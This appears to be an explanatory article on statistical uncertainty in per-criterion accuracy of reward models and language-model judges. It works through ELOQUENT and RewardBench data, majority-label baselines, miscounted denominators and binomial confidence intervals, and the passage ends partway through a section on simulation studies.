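# Statistical uncertainty in per-criterion preference accuracy estimates

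## What per-criterion preference accuracy measures

A preference model is any system that predicts which response to a prompt people will prefer. Developers of language models use preference models in both training and testing. In a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a developer trains a *reward model* on their choices, and an optimizer then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. In testing, a *language-model judge* (a language model asked which response is better) replaces human raters, who are slow and expensive. The usual measure of how well either one substitutes for people is accuracy, the share of comparisons on which it agrees with them.

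A response can be safe but useless, so a single accuracy score mixes different qualities together. Evaluators often split the score by *criterion*, a quality on which people compare responses, such as relevance, truthfulness or safety. Per-criterion accuracy is the share of comparisons on which the preference model's prediction matches the human label for that criterion. Each score is computed from a limited number of comparisons, so a different set of prompts would give a somewhat different score.

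### From a human choice to a hit or a miss

A *comparison* consists of one prompt, two responses (in some benchmarks four) and a label for the criterion. The ELOQUENT Lab, which organizes public evaluation tasks for generative language models, gives an example on its preference prediction task page with the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" Response A is one sentence naming Canberra. Response B begins with the same sentence, then describes where the city lies and adds a list of facts, including that Canberra was chosen as the capital in 1908.

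The annotator preferred A on relevance, because B goes well beyond the question, and also on naturalness and overall quality. The truthfulness label is also "A", because the annotator found inaccuracies in B, including the year. The safety label is "both good", because neither response contains anything biased, offensive or dangerous.

Now suppose a preference model predicts "A" for relevance and "both good" for truthfulness and safety. It scores a hit on relevance, a miss on truthfulness and a hit on safety. The near miss on truthfulness earns nothing, even though both responses name the right city. (Australia's parliament did in fact choose the Yass-Canberra district in 1908, so one can quarrel with the annotator here. The prediction still counts as wrong, because accuracy measures agreement with the label.) Over a whole test set the calculation is

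accuracy on a criterion = comparisons where prediction equals label ÷ all comparisons with a label for that criterion.

How the prediction comes about depends on the kind of preference model. A reward model reads the prompt with one response at a time and returns a single number. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the standard way of training it, which uses the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

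exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

The response with the higher score is the predicted winner. Accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores, so a small difference between them counts as much as a large one.

A reward model's two scores are almost never equal, so they yield "A" or "B" and practically never "both good". The model will therefore miss the safety label in the Canberra example unless the evaluator adds a rule for ties, such as counting scores within some margin as equal and using a second cutoff to separate good from bad. An ordinary reward model also gives each response only one score, so its "safety accuracy" is how often that general-purpose ranking agrees with the safety labels.

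A language-model judge can answer a separate question for each criterion, and a trained classifier can have a separate output for each. *Predicting Human Preferences using a Multi-head BERT Classifier* (Andresen, Hyrve and Løvaas, 2025) describes a classifier entered in the ELOQUENT task. It is a version of BERT, a small language model from Google, with one output layer for each of the five criteria.

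### One set of comparisons, five criteria

In the 2025 ELOQUENT task, for example, every comparison has a label for every criterion (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab*). The organizers started with 125 instructions, 25 from each of five existing collections. Four of the collections contain chat prompts, and the fifth contains news material from CNN and the Daily Mail. Several language models answered each instruction, and the organizers paired the answers.

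The number of models is slightly unclear, since the overview mentions six in its text but names five in its table (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Tulu 2 70B and Mistral 7B). Five fits the size of the dataset better. Five answers to each instruction make ten pairs, so 125 instructions would give 1,250 comparisons, close to the 1,242 in the dataset, whereas six models would have given 1,875. *Modeling human preference*, Butenko's account of leading the annotation, also gives five.

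Fifteen native English speakers labeled the pairs, and a team leader checked their work. For each pair they answered five questions: which response follows the request better (relevance), which is more human-like (naturalness), which is more truthful, which is less harmful (safety), and which is best overall. For each question they chose one of four labels:

- A is better
- B is better
- both are good
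- both are bad

Butenko also mentions an "I don't know" option, which is not among the task's four target labels.

The annotators had to judge each criterion independently because, as Butenko explains, a response can be safe but score poorly on relevance if it avoids a disturbing subject the user asked about. Truthfulness took the most checking, since annotators had to verify the claims in the responses and supply sources, while overall quality was almost entirely a matter of opinion. Each task covered all five criteria, with a short written explanation for each, and took 10 to 15 minutes on average. Annotators completed about 87 tasks each, or roughly 1,300 in total, so presumably only one person judged most pairs.

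The advantage of this design is that the truthfulness and safety scores refer to the same prompts and responses. But the design doesn't ensure that the two responses differ on any particular criterion. For example, Butenko mentions a prompt about how to care for a wooden table, and one model's answer to that would probably not be noticeably more harmful than another's.

### A separate subset for each criterion

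The other common design avoids this problem by constructing each comparison so that it has a better response. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality and safety. Each prompt belongs to one domain. Except in a domain for questions with many right answers, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, and the preference model has to pick the correct one. The safety score is the accuracy on the safety prompts, which don't count toward the factuality score.

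For factuality, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary responses from a pool of language models, plus responses from models told to insert subtle errors. GPT-4o labeled each response accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed. In one example, about the difference between Test and one-day cricket, an inaccurate response contains a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes.

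The safety prompts come from CoCoNot, an earlier collection of requests that a model should not simply fulfill. GPT-4o graded the responses using written rubrics, and every item was then checked by hand. A typical prompt is a request for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The correct response is a refusal, and the three wrong ones comply.

The same criterion name can mean different things in different benchmarks. "Safety" in ELOQUENT means that a person found one of two chat responses less harmful, while in RewardBench 2 it mostly means recognizing the response that handles a risky request as the rubric prescribes. The RewardBench 2 factuality label comes from the agreement of two language models, which the researchers spot-checked, so it is not strictly a human label. Accuracy is calculated the same way in all these cases, with the benchmark's reference answer in place of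 the human label.

Evaluators also differ in how they present the four responses to a language-model judge. Malik and colleagues use two methods. In the first, the judge sees all four responses at once and picks the best. In the second, it rates each response separately from 1 to 10, which produces many ties. A two-way tie for first place that includes the correct response earns half a point. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a later paper on instructions for judges, uses the first method, with the responses shuffled and the score averaged over three runs.

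The four-response format replaced the pairs used in the original RewardBench of 2024, in which Lambert and colleagues gave each prompt one "chosen" and one "rejected" response. A reward model was correct if it scored the chosen response higher. Leading models soon did very well on that test, and Malik and colleagues found that models score about 20 points lower on its successor.

### Chance levels

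Part of that drop is built into the format. With two responses, a coin flip picks the better one half the time, so chance accuracy is 50%. With four responses it is 25%. ELOQUENT shows only two responses but has four labels, and there too a random guess is right 25% of the time. This holds whatever the mix of labels, since a guess drawn evenly from four options matches any given label with probability one quarter. (Always guessing the most frequent label can do far better than that, which matters a great deal for safety.)

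A four-response comparison is also harder for a model that is well above chance. Suppose a reward model ranks the correct response above any one wrong response 80% of the time. If the three pairwise results were independent, it would rank the correct response above all three wrong ones about 51% of the time (0.8³). The true figure will usually be higher, because all three results depend on the correct response's score and so tend to be positively correlated. The same reward model could therefore score 80% under the old format and 60% under the new one.

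An accuracy score means little without the chance level. A score of 62% is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect accuracy if chance is 50%, and about half of the way if chance is 25%.

### What the score is an estimate of

A reward model that picks the correct response on 405 of 450 safety prompts has an accuracy of 90% on those prompts. Barring randomness in the software, running it again would give the same 405 correct responses, so it is not obvious where any uncertainty comes from.

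Hardly anyone cares about those 450 prompts for their own sake. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two quantities that a single percentage can represent. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. *Generalized accuracy* is performance across all similar questions, of which the test contains only a sample. The full document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), develops a statistical model for both. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for chance in which questions were included in the test. NIST gives the example of GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, on which two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without a clear difference in generalized accuracy.

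Someone choosing a reward model for future use wants to know its generalized accuracy. For a single criterion, this is the rate at which the model agrees with the labels across the whole population of prompts from which the test prompts came. The test score estimates this rate.

That population takes some thought to define, because benchmark builders rarely sample prompts at random from a larger set. For ELOQUENT it is roughly "instructions like those in the five collections, answered by these five models and judged by annotators like these fifteen". Butenko adds that annotators were told to skip any task that would take over 30 minutes or that required university-level knowledge of a field, so a truthfulness accuracy from this dataset is weak evidence of agreement with experts on pharmacology. RewardBench 2's safety domain leaves out some categories on which people disagree about how a model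 should behave, so its score applies to the less contested cases. Formulas for sampling error don't correct for a mismatch between the benchmark's population and the one a user cares about.

### Standard error, confidence interval and p-value

The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that comes from having sampled only some comparisons. Score each comparison 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and let p be the true accuracy. A single result then has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent results has a variance n times smaller, and the square root of that is the standard error:

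standard error = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n).

Since nobody knows the true p, one puts the observed accuracy in its place.

If a preference model gets 62 of 100 two-response comparisons right, the standard error of its accuracy is sqrt(0.62 × 0.38/100) = 0.049, or about 4.9 percentage points. With 400 comparisons and the same accuracy, it would be 2.4 points, because halving the standard error takes four times the data.

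A result can lie between 0 and 1 if ties earn partial credit or the evaluator averages several runs. The standard error then follows the general version of the formula, which NIST gives as the standard deviation of the results divided by √n. Both versions require the comparisons to be independent, and ten pairs built on the same ELOQUENT prompt are not.

A *confidence interval* is a range computed by a method whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The simplest method takes 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In the example, this gives 62% ± 9.5 percentage points, or 52.5% to 71.5%. The 95% describes how often the method succeeds over many samples, not the probability that this particular interval contains the true accuracy, although people often misread it that way.

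A *p-value* is the probability, under a specific assumption, of a result at least as far from what that assumption predicts as the one observed. (This p is unrelated to the p in the formula.) For instance, if the preference model is only guessing, it will average 50 hits out of 100, and the probability of a result 12 or more away from that (at least 62 hits or at most 38) is about 2.1%. This is below the conventional 5% threshold, so guessing is rejected as the explanation. The 2.1% is not the probability that the model is guessing, which also depends on how plausible guessing was beforehand.

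In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urges researchers to use statistical tools of this kind to analyze language model tests in general, and illustrates them by comparing two imaginary models on three well-known tests. Per-criterion preference scores need the same treatment, but they are harder to analyze because the n in the formula may be a poor guide to how many comparisons provide information about the criterion.

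## Counting the comparisons that carry information

Before computing a standard error, an evaluator should find how many comparisons the score rests on, check that number against the published percentages, count the comparisons in which people preferred one response, and calculate what a model would score by giving the same answer every time. For the safety labels in the ELOQUENT task, an accuracy of 96% is slightly worse than this baseline.

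### From percentages back to counts

ELOQUENT has a development split of 99 labeled comparisons for tuning systems and a much larger test split for final scores. Andresen and colleagues published the share of each label in the development split. Multiplying these shares by 99 and rounding gives counts that add up to 99 on every criterion. The last three columns of the table give the number of correct predictions out of 99 for a model that always predicts the most frequent label, for Andresen and colleagues' BERT classifier, and for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model that the organizers proposed as a baseline judge.

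| Criterion | A | B | Both good | Both bad | Most frequent label | Classifier | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 21 | 9 | 67 | 2 | 67 | 58 | 26 |
| Naturalness | 51 | 21 | 20 | 7 | 51 | 51 | 35 |
| Truthfulness | 6 | 6 | 85 | 2 | 85 | 82 | 9 |
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 96 | 0 | 96 | 95 | 8 |
| Overall quality | 56 | 26 | 13 | 4 | 56 | 57 | 52 |

Converting percentages to counts also catches errors. Andresen and colleagues report Llama's safety accuracy as 9.08% in one table and 8.08% in another. Eight hits out of 99 is 8.08% and nine is 9.09%, so no count out of 99 gives 9.08%, and 8.08% is presumably correct.

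The same trick settles a question about the test split. The organizers' overview puts the dataset at 1,242 comparisons, while Andresen and colleagues put the test split at 1,248. Their classifier's test accuracies are 51.20%, 31.09%, 81.41%, 90.95% and 24.68%. With 1,248 comparisons, these correspond to 639, 388, 1,016, 1,135 and 308 hits. With 1,242, no whole number of hits produces any of the five percentages, so 1,248 must be the denominator behind these scores. (The check needs enough decimal places. Any percentage with one decimal place is possible once there are 1,000 comparisons or more.)

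### A high score for always answering "both good"

A comparison is *decisive* if people preferred one response rather than calling both good or both bad. The development split has 82 decisive comparisons for overall quality and 72 for naturalness, but only 12 for truthfulness and 3 for safety.

The *majority-label baseline* is the accuracy a model would get by always predicting the most frequent label. For safety, that label is "both good", and the baseline is 96/99, or 97.0%. The trained classifier gets 95/99, or 96.0%. It also trails the baseline on truthfulness (82 correct predictions against 85) and relevance (58 against 67), ties it on naturalness, and beats it only on overall quality, by one correct prediction.

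The classifier got 95 out of 99 comparisons right, so it made four mistakes. It could have missed all three decisive comparisons and raised one false alarm, meaning that it gave some other label to a pair that the annotator called "both good". Or it could have gotten all three decisive comparisons right and raised four false alarms. The accuracy is 96.0% either way. Plain accuracy on this criterion mostly measures how rarely a model raises false alarms. It barely depends on whether the model can recognize the more harmful response, which is probably what people want a safety score to measure.

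Andresen and colleagues noticed the resemblance to the majority label. For 61 of the 99 pairs, the classifier had answered "both good" on every criterion except naturalness, and its safety accuracy was 95.96% under all four training settings they tried. They point out that the classifier sometimes chooses other labels, so it isn't simply repeating the most frequent one. On safety, however, those choices left it with one fewer correct answer than it would have had by always choosing the majority label. They conclude that it remains unclear whether the classifier learned the task.

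Llama's scores show the opposite problem. Its 8 hits on safety are far below the 25 that random guessing would give, and Andresen and colleagues suspect that it has a strong tendency to pick "A" or "B". Only 3 of the 99 safety comparisons are decisive, so a model that always picked one or the other could score at most 3, even if it always judged correctly which response was more harmful. Llama's 8 hits could include all three decisive comparisons or none of them.

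The baseline has to come from the same split as the score. On naturalness, the classifier always predicted "A", because Andresen and colleagues had no suitable training labels for that criterion and marked every training example "A". Its accuracy fell from 51.5% on the development split to 31.1% on the test split because "A" was a less common label in the test data. Andresen and colleagues attribute the surplus of "A" labels in the development split to the random order of the responses. The better response came first in 51 pairs and second in 21. If a coin flip had set the order of each pair, an imbalance this large would occur less than once in a thousand times, so the order was probably not random.

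### Alternatives to plain accuracy

The most direct remedy is to compute accuracy only on decisive comparisons, where chance accuracy is 50%. This suits ordinary reward models, which can't predict ties. If a judge can choose among all four labels, the evaluator must decide whether to count "both good" as a miss on a decisive comparison or require the judge to pick a side.

Counting only decisive comparisons discards nearly the whole sample. With 3 safety comparisons, the only possible scores are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, and random guessing gets all three right one time in eight. If the true accuracy is 50%, the standard error is 29 percentage points for safety and 14 points for the 12 truthfulness comparisons. Decisive accuracy also ignores false alarms, so a judge's score doesn't fall if it flags every harmless pair as dangerous.

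*Balanced accuracy* keeps all the comparisons but gives each label equal weight. It is the average, over the labels, of the share of comparisons with that label that the model gets right:

balanced accuracy = (1/K) × sum over labels of (hits on the label ÷ comparisons with the label),

where K is the number of labels that occur. A model that always gives the same answer scores 1/K, however common that answer is. On ELOQUENT's safety labels K is 3, since nobody chose "both bad", and the constant answer "both good" earns 33.3%.

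*Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance. Let p₀ be the observed accuracy, and let pₑ be the accuracy one would expect if the model used each label as often as it does but without any relation to the human labels. Then

kappa = (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a model that always gives the same answer. It would therefore be 0 for the classifier's naturalness predictions on both splits, despite the 20-point drop in accuracy.

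Here is how these measures treat the two explanations of the classifier's 95 hits. (For kappa, the table assumes that the classifier answered "both good" whenever it missed a decisive comparison.)

| Safety predictions | Plain accuracy | Decisive only | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "both good" | 97.0% | 0 of 3 | 33.3% | 0 |
| No decisive comparison right, one false alarm | 96.0% | 0 of 3 | 33.0% | −0.01 |
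| All decisive comparisons right, four false alarms | 96.0% | 3 of 3 | 98.6% | 0.59 |

All three alternatives distinguish a useless classifier from an excellent one, which plain accuracy cannot do, but they depend on the same three comparisons. Under balanced accuracy, the single comparison labeled "A" determines a third of the safety score, while each "both good" comparison counts for about a third of a percentage point. Kappa is just as fragile. If the classifier in the second row had gotten one more decisive comparison right, its kappa would have been 0.39 instead of −0.01. Merging "A" and "B" into one class is reasonable because the order of the responses has no meaning, and it helps balanced accuracy a little, but each decisive comparison would still count for 17 points.

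Plain accuracy has a standard error of only 2 points here, but that is a poor reason to prefer it, because hardly anyone wants to know the quantity it estimates. The best thing to publish is the full table of predicted labels against human labels, which lets readers compute any of these measures and see how few comparisons they are based on.

Labeling more comparisons adds decisive ones slowly. At the rates in the development split, an evaluator would need about 825 comparisons to get 100 decisive ones for truthfulness, and 3,300 to get 100 for safety. At ELOQUENT's 10 to 15 minutes per task, the safety comparisons would take 550 to 825 hours. Comparisons built to differ on the criterion, like those in RewardBench 2, take far less labeling time per decisive result.

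### How large the benchmark subsets are

The original RewardBench has 740 safety comparisons and no subset for truthfulness. Lambert and colleagues drew the safety comparisons from five sources. In four of them the better response is a refusal: 100 requests for dangerous content, 100 for offensive content, 154 prompts from XSTest and 136 from Do-Not-Answer. The fifth has 250 harmless XSTest prompts that sound alarming, where the better response is an answer. RewardBench 2 has 450 safety prompts and 475 factuality prompts. Malik and colleagues give its total size as both 1,865 and 1,876, but the six domains add up to 1,865.

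*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models can detect small differences in content despite differences in style. Its safety set has 284 harmful prompts, for which the worse response comes from a language model without safety training, and a group of harmless prompts, for which the worse response is a refusal. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 441 safety prompts in total, which leaves 157 harmless ones. It also lists 129 chat prompts, which are the closest RM-Bench has to a general truthfulness subset, since the benchmark inserts errors into responses.

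Small subsets have a long history in this field. In 2021, Askell and colleagues released an early set of comparisons for testing whether models are helpful, honest and harmless. Lambert and colleagues list 221 comparisons in the set, which would be only about 74 per quality if divided evenly.

| Benchmark | Safety | Truthfulness or factuality |
|---|---|---|
| ELOQUENT development split | 99, of which 3 decisive | 99, of which 12 decisive |
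| RewardBench | 740 (490 to refuse, 250 to answer) | none |
| RewardBench 2 | 450 | 475 |
| RM-Bench | 441 (284 to refuse, 157 to answer) | none (129 chat prompts) |
| Helpful, honest, harmless set | part of 221 | part of 221 |

RM-Bench's safety set has 441 prompts. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains that the benchmark contains each response in three styles, from short and plain to long and heavily formatted. Pairing every style of the better response with every style of the worse one produces nine comparisons per prompt, or 3,969 for safety. These comparisons are far from independent, so 3,969 is the wrong n for the standard error formula. If the nine results for each prompt always agreed, using 3,969 would make the interval three times too narrow.

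RewardBench and RM-Bench also draw on some of the same sources, including XSTest and Do-Not-Answer, so good safety scores on both are weaker evidence than good scores on two tests with separate sources.

### When the reported denominator is wrong

Published counts are sometimes wrong, even in papers that otherwise use the benchmark correctly. *RIGHTDIFF* lists RewardBench as having 1,431 safety comparisons and 740 reasoning comparisons. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, give the same numbers. The original paper has them the other way around, and its components confirm this. The five safety sources add up to 740, while 447 math problems and six sets of 164 programming problems add up to 1,431. The two 2026 papers share a first author and have nearly identical descriptions of the benchmark, so this looks like one slip that was copied. (Both also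 give 350 chat comparisons, where the original has 358.)

The mistake probably didn't affect the accuracies, since both papers use the official data and scoring rules, but it would affect any interval computed from the stated count. The larger RIGHTDIFF model has a safety accuracy of 86.0% on RewardBench. The simple 95% interval around it is ± 2.5 points with n = 740 and ± 1.8 points with n = 1,431.

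Llama 3.1 70B scores 82.8% on the same subset, 3.2 points lower. If we treat the two scores as independent (a simplification, since both models judged the same prompts), the margin of error for the difference is 3.7 points with the correct count and 2.7 points with the wrong one. The wrong count would therefore make a gap that could easily be noise look statistically significant.

Smaller discrepancies may have a good explanation. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, list 441 safety prompts for RewardBench 2 instead of 450. RM-Bench's safety set also has 441 prompts, but this seems to be a coincidence. They mention that sample sizes differ slightly between their experiments because a content filter refused some queries, though they don't connect this to the 441. We can confirm the original count from the safety accuracies that Malik and colleagues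 list for 17 reward models that output a single number, all of which correspond to a whole number of hits out of 450.

Losing nine of 450 prompts hardly changes the standard error, but it can move a score by up to 2 points. The loss isn't random, because a content filter presumably removes the most blatantly harmful prompts. Comparing judges only on the prompts that all of them scored avoids this problem. Lail and Markham repeated one of their main comparisons this way, on a common set of 1,710 examples.

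A correct count can overstate the information in a score if the evaluator weights the comparisons unequally. RewardBench's reasoning score gives math and programming equal weight, although it has fewer than half as many math problems as programming problems. If accuracy is the same on both, the 1,431 comparisons are as informative as about 1,230 equally weighted ones.

### Two opposite skills in one safety score

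On benchmarks without a "both good" label, a model can still score well above 50% by following a fixed rule. On RewardBench, a model that always prefers the refusal gets 490 of 740 safety comparisons right, or 66%. On RM-Bench, it gets 64%. These figures are baselines, like the majority-label baseline, and they make a safety accuracy of 70% much less impressive than it would be against a baseline of 50%.

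In RewardBench 2, the correct response to a safety prompt is always the one that declines to comply, so a reward model that always prefers declining would get a perfect score on these prompts. A high score is therefore no evidence that a reward model favors complying with harmless requests.

Lambert and colleagues break down the safety results of eight reward models by source, which makes it possible to separate the two skills:

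| Reward model | Prompts to refuse (490) | Prompts to answer (250) | Published safety score | Recomputed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | 81.4% | 90.4% | 83.9% | 84.5% |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 89.0% | 56.8% | 82.6% | 78.1% |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 86.3% | 41.6% | 76.3% | 71.2% |
| UltraRM 13B | 39.2% | 94.8% | 54.3% | 58.0% |

Qwen wrongly prefers a refusal for most of the harmless prompts, and UltraRM wrongly prefers compliance for most of the harmful ones. Developers of a children's tutor and a research assistant would weigh these errors very differently, but the combined score does not show which error a model tends to make.

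The last column differs from the published one, apparently because of another denominator error. Lambert and colleagues intended each prompt to count equally within the safety score. But the published scores of all eight models match an average that gives the XSTest prompts to refuse a weight of 250 and the XSTest prompts to answer a weight of 154, the reverse of their actual numbers. Every accuracy on the prompts to answer is a multiple of 0.4 points, which fits 250 prompts but not 154. The swap favors models that refuse too much, and correcting it widens Tulu's lead over StableLM from 1.3 points to 6.4. The error may have been corrected later, because *RIGHTDIFF* lists ArmoRM, another of the eight models, at 90.5%, which agrees with the corrected weights, whereas the original paper lists it at 92.2%.

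A combined score can also hide a change. Wang and colleagues retrained a reward model to reduce its preference for long, formatted responses, then tested it on RM-Bench. Averaged over all the style pairings, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 97.3% on harmful prompts and from 87.8% to 72.2% on harmless ones. On the harmless pairings where the better response was also longer or more formatted, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. A refusal is usually much shorter than a real answer, so a model that has learned to penalize length may start to favor refusals. RM-Bench's official scoring weights the two kinds of prompts by how many there are of each, so a loss of about 16 points on harmless prompts becomes a loss of 6 points on safety.

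Wang and colleagues caught the problem because they reported the two halves separately. Separate estimates are less precise, however. At the same accuracy, the standard error on RM-Bench's 157 harmless prompts is 1.7 times as large as on all 441.

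## A confidence interval for one model on one criterion

The simple interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed accuracy works well for a model that gets about 70% of 1,000 comparisons right, but per-criterion scores are often close to 100% or based on few comparisons. On ELOQUENT's safety labels, accuracy can be close to 100%, and the development split has only 3 decisive comparisons for safety and 12 for truthfulness. In such cases the simple interval can extend above 100% or shrink to a single point. Better methods exist and are about as easy to use.

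### Four methods

Suppose a preference model gets x of n comparisons right, so its observed accuracy is p̂ = x/n. For a 95% interval, let z = 1.96. All the methods below assume the comparisons are independent.

Statisticians call the simple interval the *Wald interval*:

p̂ ± z × sqrt(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center. The formula also approximates the standard error by using the estimate p̂ in place of the true accuracy p. This approximation is poor when the accuracy is near 100%, because a lucky sample with very few misses both raises the estimate and shrinks the standard error, making the interval too high and too narrow.

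The *Wilson interval* avoids the second approximation. It contains every candidate accuracy p for which the observed score would be unsurprising, with the standard error calculated from the candidate itself:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × sqrt(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × sqrt(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

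For example, suppose a model got 96 of 99 comparisons right. Its score of 97.0% is 5 points above a possible true accuracy of 92%. The Wald standard error is 1.7 points, so the gap is 2.9 standard errors and the Wald interval excludes 92%. But if the true accuracy were 92%, the standard error would be 2.7 points and the gap only 1.8 standard errors, so the Wilson interval includes 92%.

The midpoint of the Wilson interval is (x + z²/2)/(n + z²), which is almost the accuracy after adding two hits and two misses to the data. The *Agresti-Coull interval* is a shortcut that applies the Wald formula to the data with these four observations added.

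The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses the binomial distribution instead of the normal distribution, so it works with the exact probability of each possible number of hits. The lower limit is the accuracy at which x or more hits would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the accuracy at which x or fewer hits would have that probability. If every prediction is right, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit is 0.025^(1/n).

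A Bayesian interval starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what accuracies are plausible before anyone sees the data. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. With a Beta(a, a) prior, the distribution after seeing the data is

Beta(x + a, n − x + a),

and the interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. Setting a = 1 gives the *uniform prior*, under which all accuracies are equally plausible. Setting a = 1/2 gives the *Jeffreys prior*, which puts more weight near 0% and 100%. Unlike a confidence interval, this one has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, if one accepts the prior.

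SciPy, a standard Python library, has functions for the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals and for the Beta distribution, so each method takes a line or two of code.

### Three cases from ELOQUENT

The constant answer "both good" is right on 96 of the 99 safety comparisons in the development split. For the decisive comparisons, suppose a preference model gets all 3 right on safety and 9 of 12 right on truthfulness. The 95% intervals, in percent, are:

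| Method | 96 of 99 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 93.6 to 100.3 | 100 to 100 | 50.5 to 99.5 |
| Wilson | 91.5 to 99.0 | 43.9 to 100 | 46.8 to 91.1 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 91.4 to 99.4 | 29.2 to 100 | 42.8 to 94.5 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 91.5 to 98.9 | 39.8 to 99.4 | 46.2 to 90.9 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 92.1 to 99.1 | 46.4 to 100 | 47.1 to 92.4 |

With 96 of 99 correct, the Wald interval includes impossible accuracies above 100%. The more serious problem is that its lower limit is about 2 points too high, which cutting the interval off at 100% would not fix. The other methods agree closely with one another.

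With 3 of 3 correct, the Wald interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model never errs. Every other interval includes 50%, so a perfect score on the decisive safety comparisons is compatible with random guessing. Their lower limits differ by up to 17 points, which suggests that there are too few data for any of these intervals to be informative.

The Wald interval for 9 of 12 is more misleading because it looks reasonable. Its lower end is just above 50%, so a reader would conclude that the model beats chance on truthfulness. The other four intervals correctly include 50%, because 12 fair coin flips would give a result at least this far from 6 heads about 15% of the time.

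Some evaluators would refuse to calculate an interval in the last two cases. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That cutoff is partly a judgment call, but both decisive subsets fall below it. I would still rather see an interval from 29% to 100% than a score of 100% with no interval.

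On safety, Andresen and colleagues' classifier got 95 of 99 right on the development split, which gives a Wald interval of 92.1% to 99.8% and a Wilson interval of 90.1% to 98.4%. Its accuracy on the much larger test split was 90.95%, which is inside the Wilson interval but outside the Wald interval. A single result like this is only weak evidence for preferring the Wilson interval, especially since the test score has its own sampling error and the two splits differed noticeably in their naturalness labels.

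### How often the intervals are right

The *coverage* of a method is the share of repeated samples in which its interval contains the true accuracy. For a 95% interval it should be close to 95%. If we fix the true accuracy and the sample size, we can calculate coverage exactly by listing the possible numbers of misses, checking which ones lead to an interval that contains the truth, and adding up their probabilities. Here is the result for 100 comparisons and a true accuracy of 95%, where the average sample has 5 misses:

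| Method | Misses for which the interval contains 95% | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 3 to 11 | 87.7% |
| Wilson | 1 to 9 | 96.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1 to 10 | 98.3% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1 to 9 | 96.6% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 2 to 9 | 93.5% |

The Wald interval fails mostly in samples with unusually few misses. About 12% of samples have two or fewer, and in all of them the whole interval lies above the true accuracy.

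Coverage jumps around because the number of misses has to be a whole number. In the classic study of the problem, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how erratic the Wald interval is. With n = 100, its coverage is 95.2% if the true proportion is 0.106 and 91.1% if it is 0.107. (The formulas treat hits and misses alike, so these figures apply equally to accuracies of 89.4% and 89.3%.)

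A larger sample can reduce coverage. When the true miss rate is 0.5% (an accuracy of 99.5%), coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at n = 591, then drops to 79.2% at n = 592. It drops because the interval computed from a sample with exactly one miss barely includes the true miss rate at n = 591 and barely excludes it at n = 592. About 15% of samples have exactly one miss, which accounts for the size of the drop.

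Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples, they find these two and the Agresti-Coull interval very similar, and suggest Agresti-Coull because it is the simplest. They call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". It guarantees at least 95% coverage, but because it allows at most 2.5% error on each side and the possible results are discrete, its actual error rate is usually well below 5%, and the interval is wider as a result. Agresti and Coull (2001), in a comment published with the article, broadly agree, but prefer the Wilson interval to their own in practice and keep theirs for elementary teaching.

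### A simulation with language model tests in mind

Statisticians have long known these results, yet the Wald interval remains common in tests of language models. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against this interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each accuracy, they generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (n = 3, 10, 30 and 100), which made 80,000 datasets in total. They knew the true accuracy behind each dataset, so they could count how often each kind of interval contained it. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

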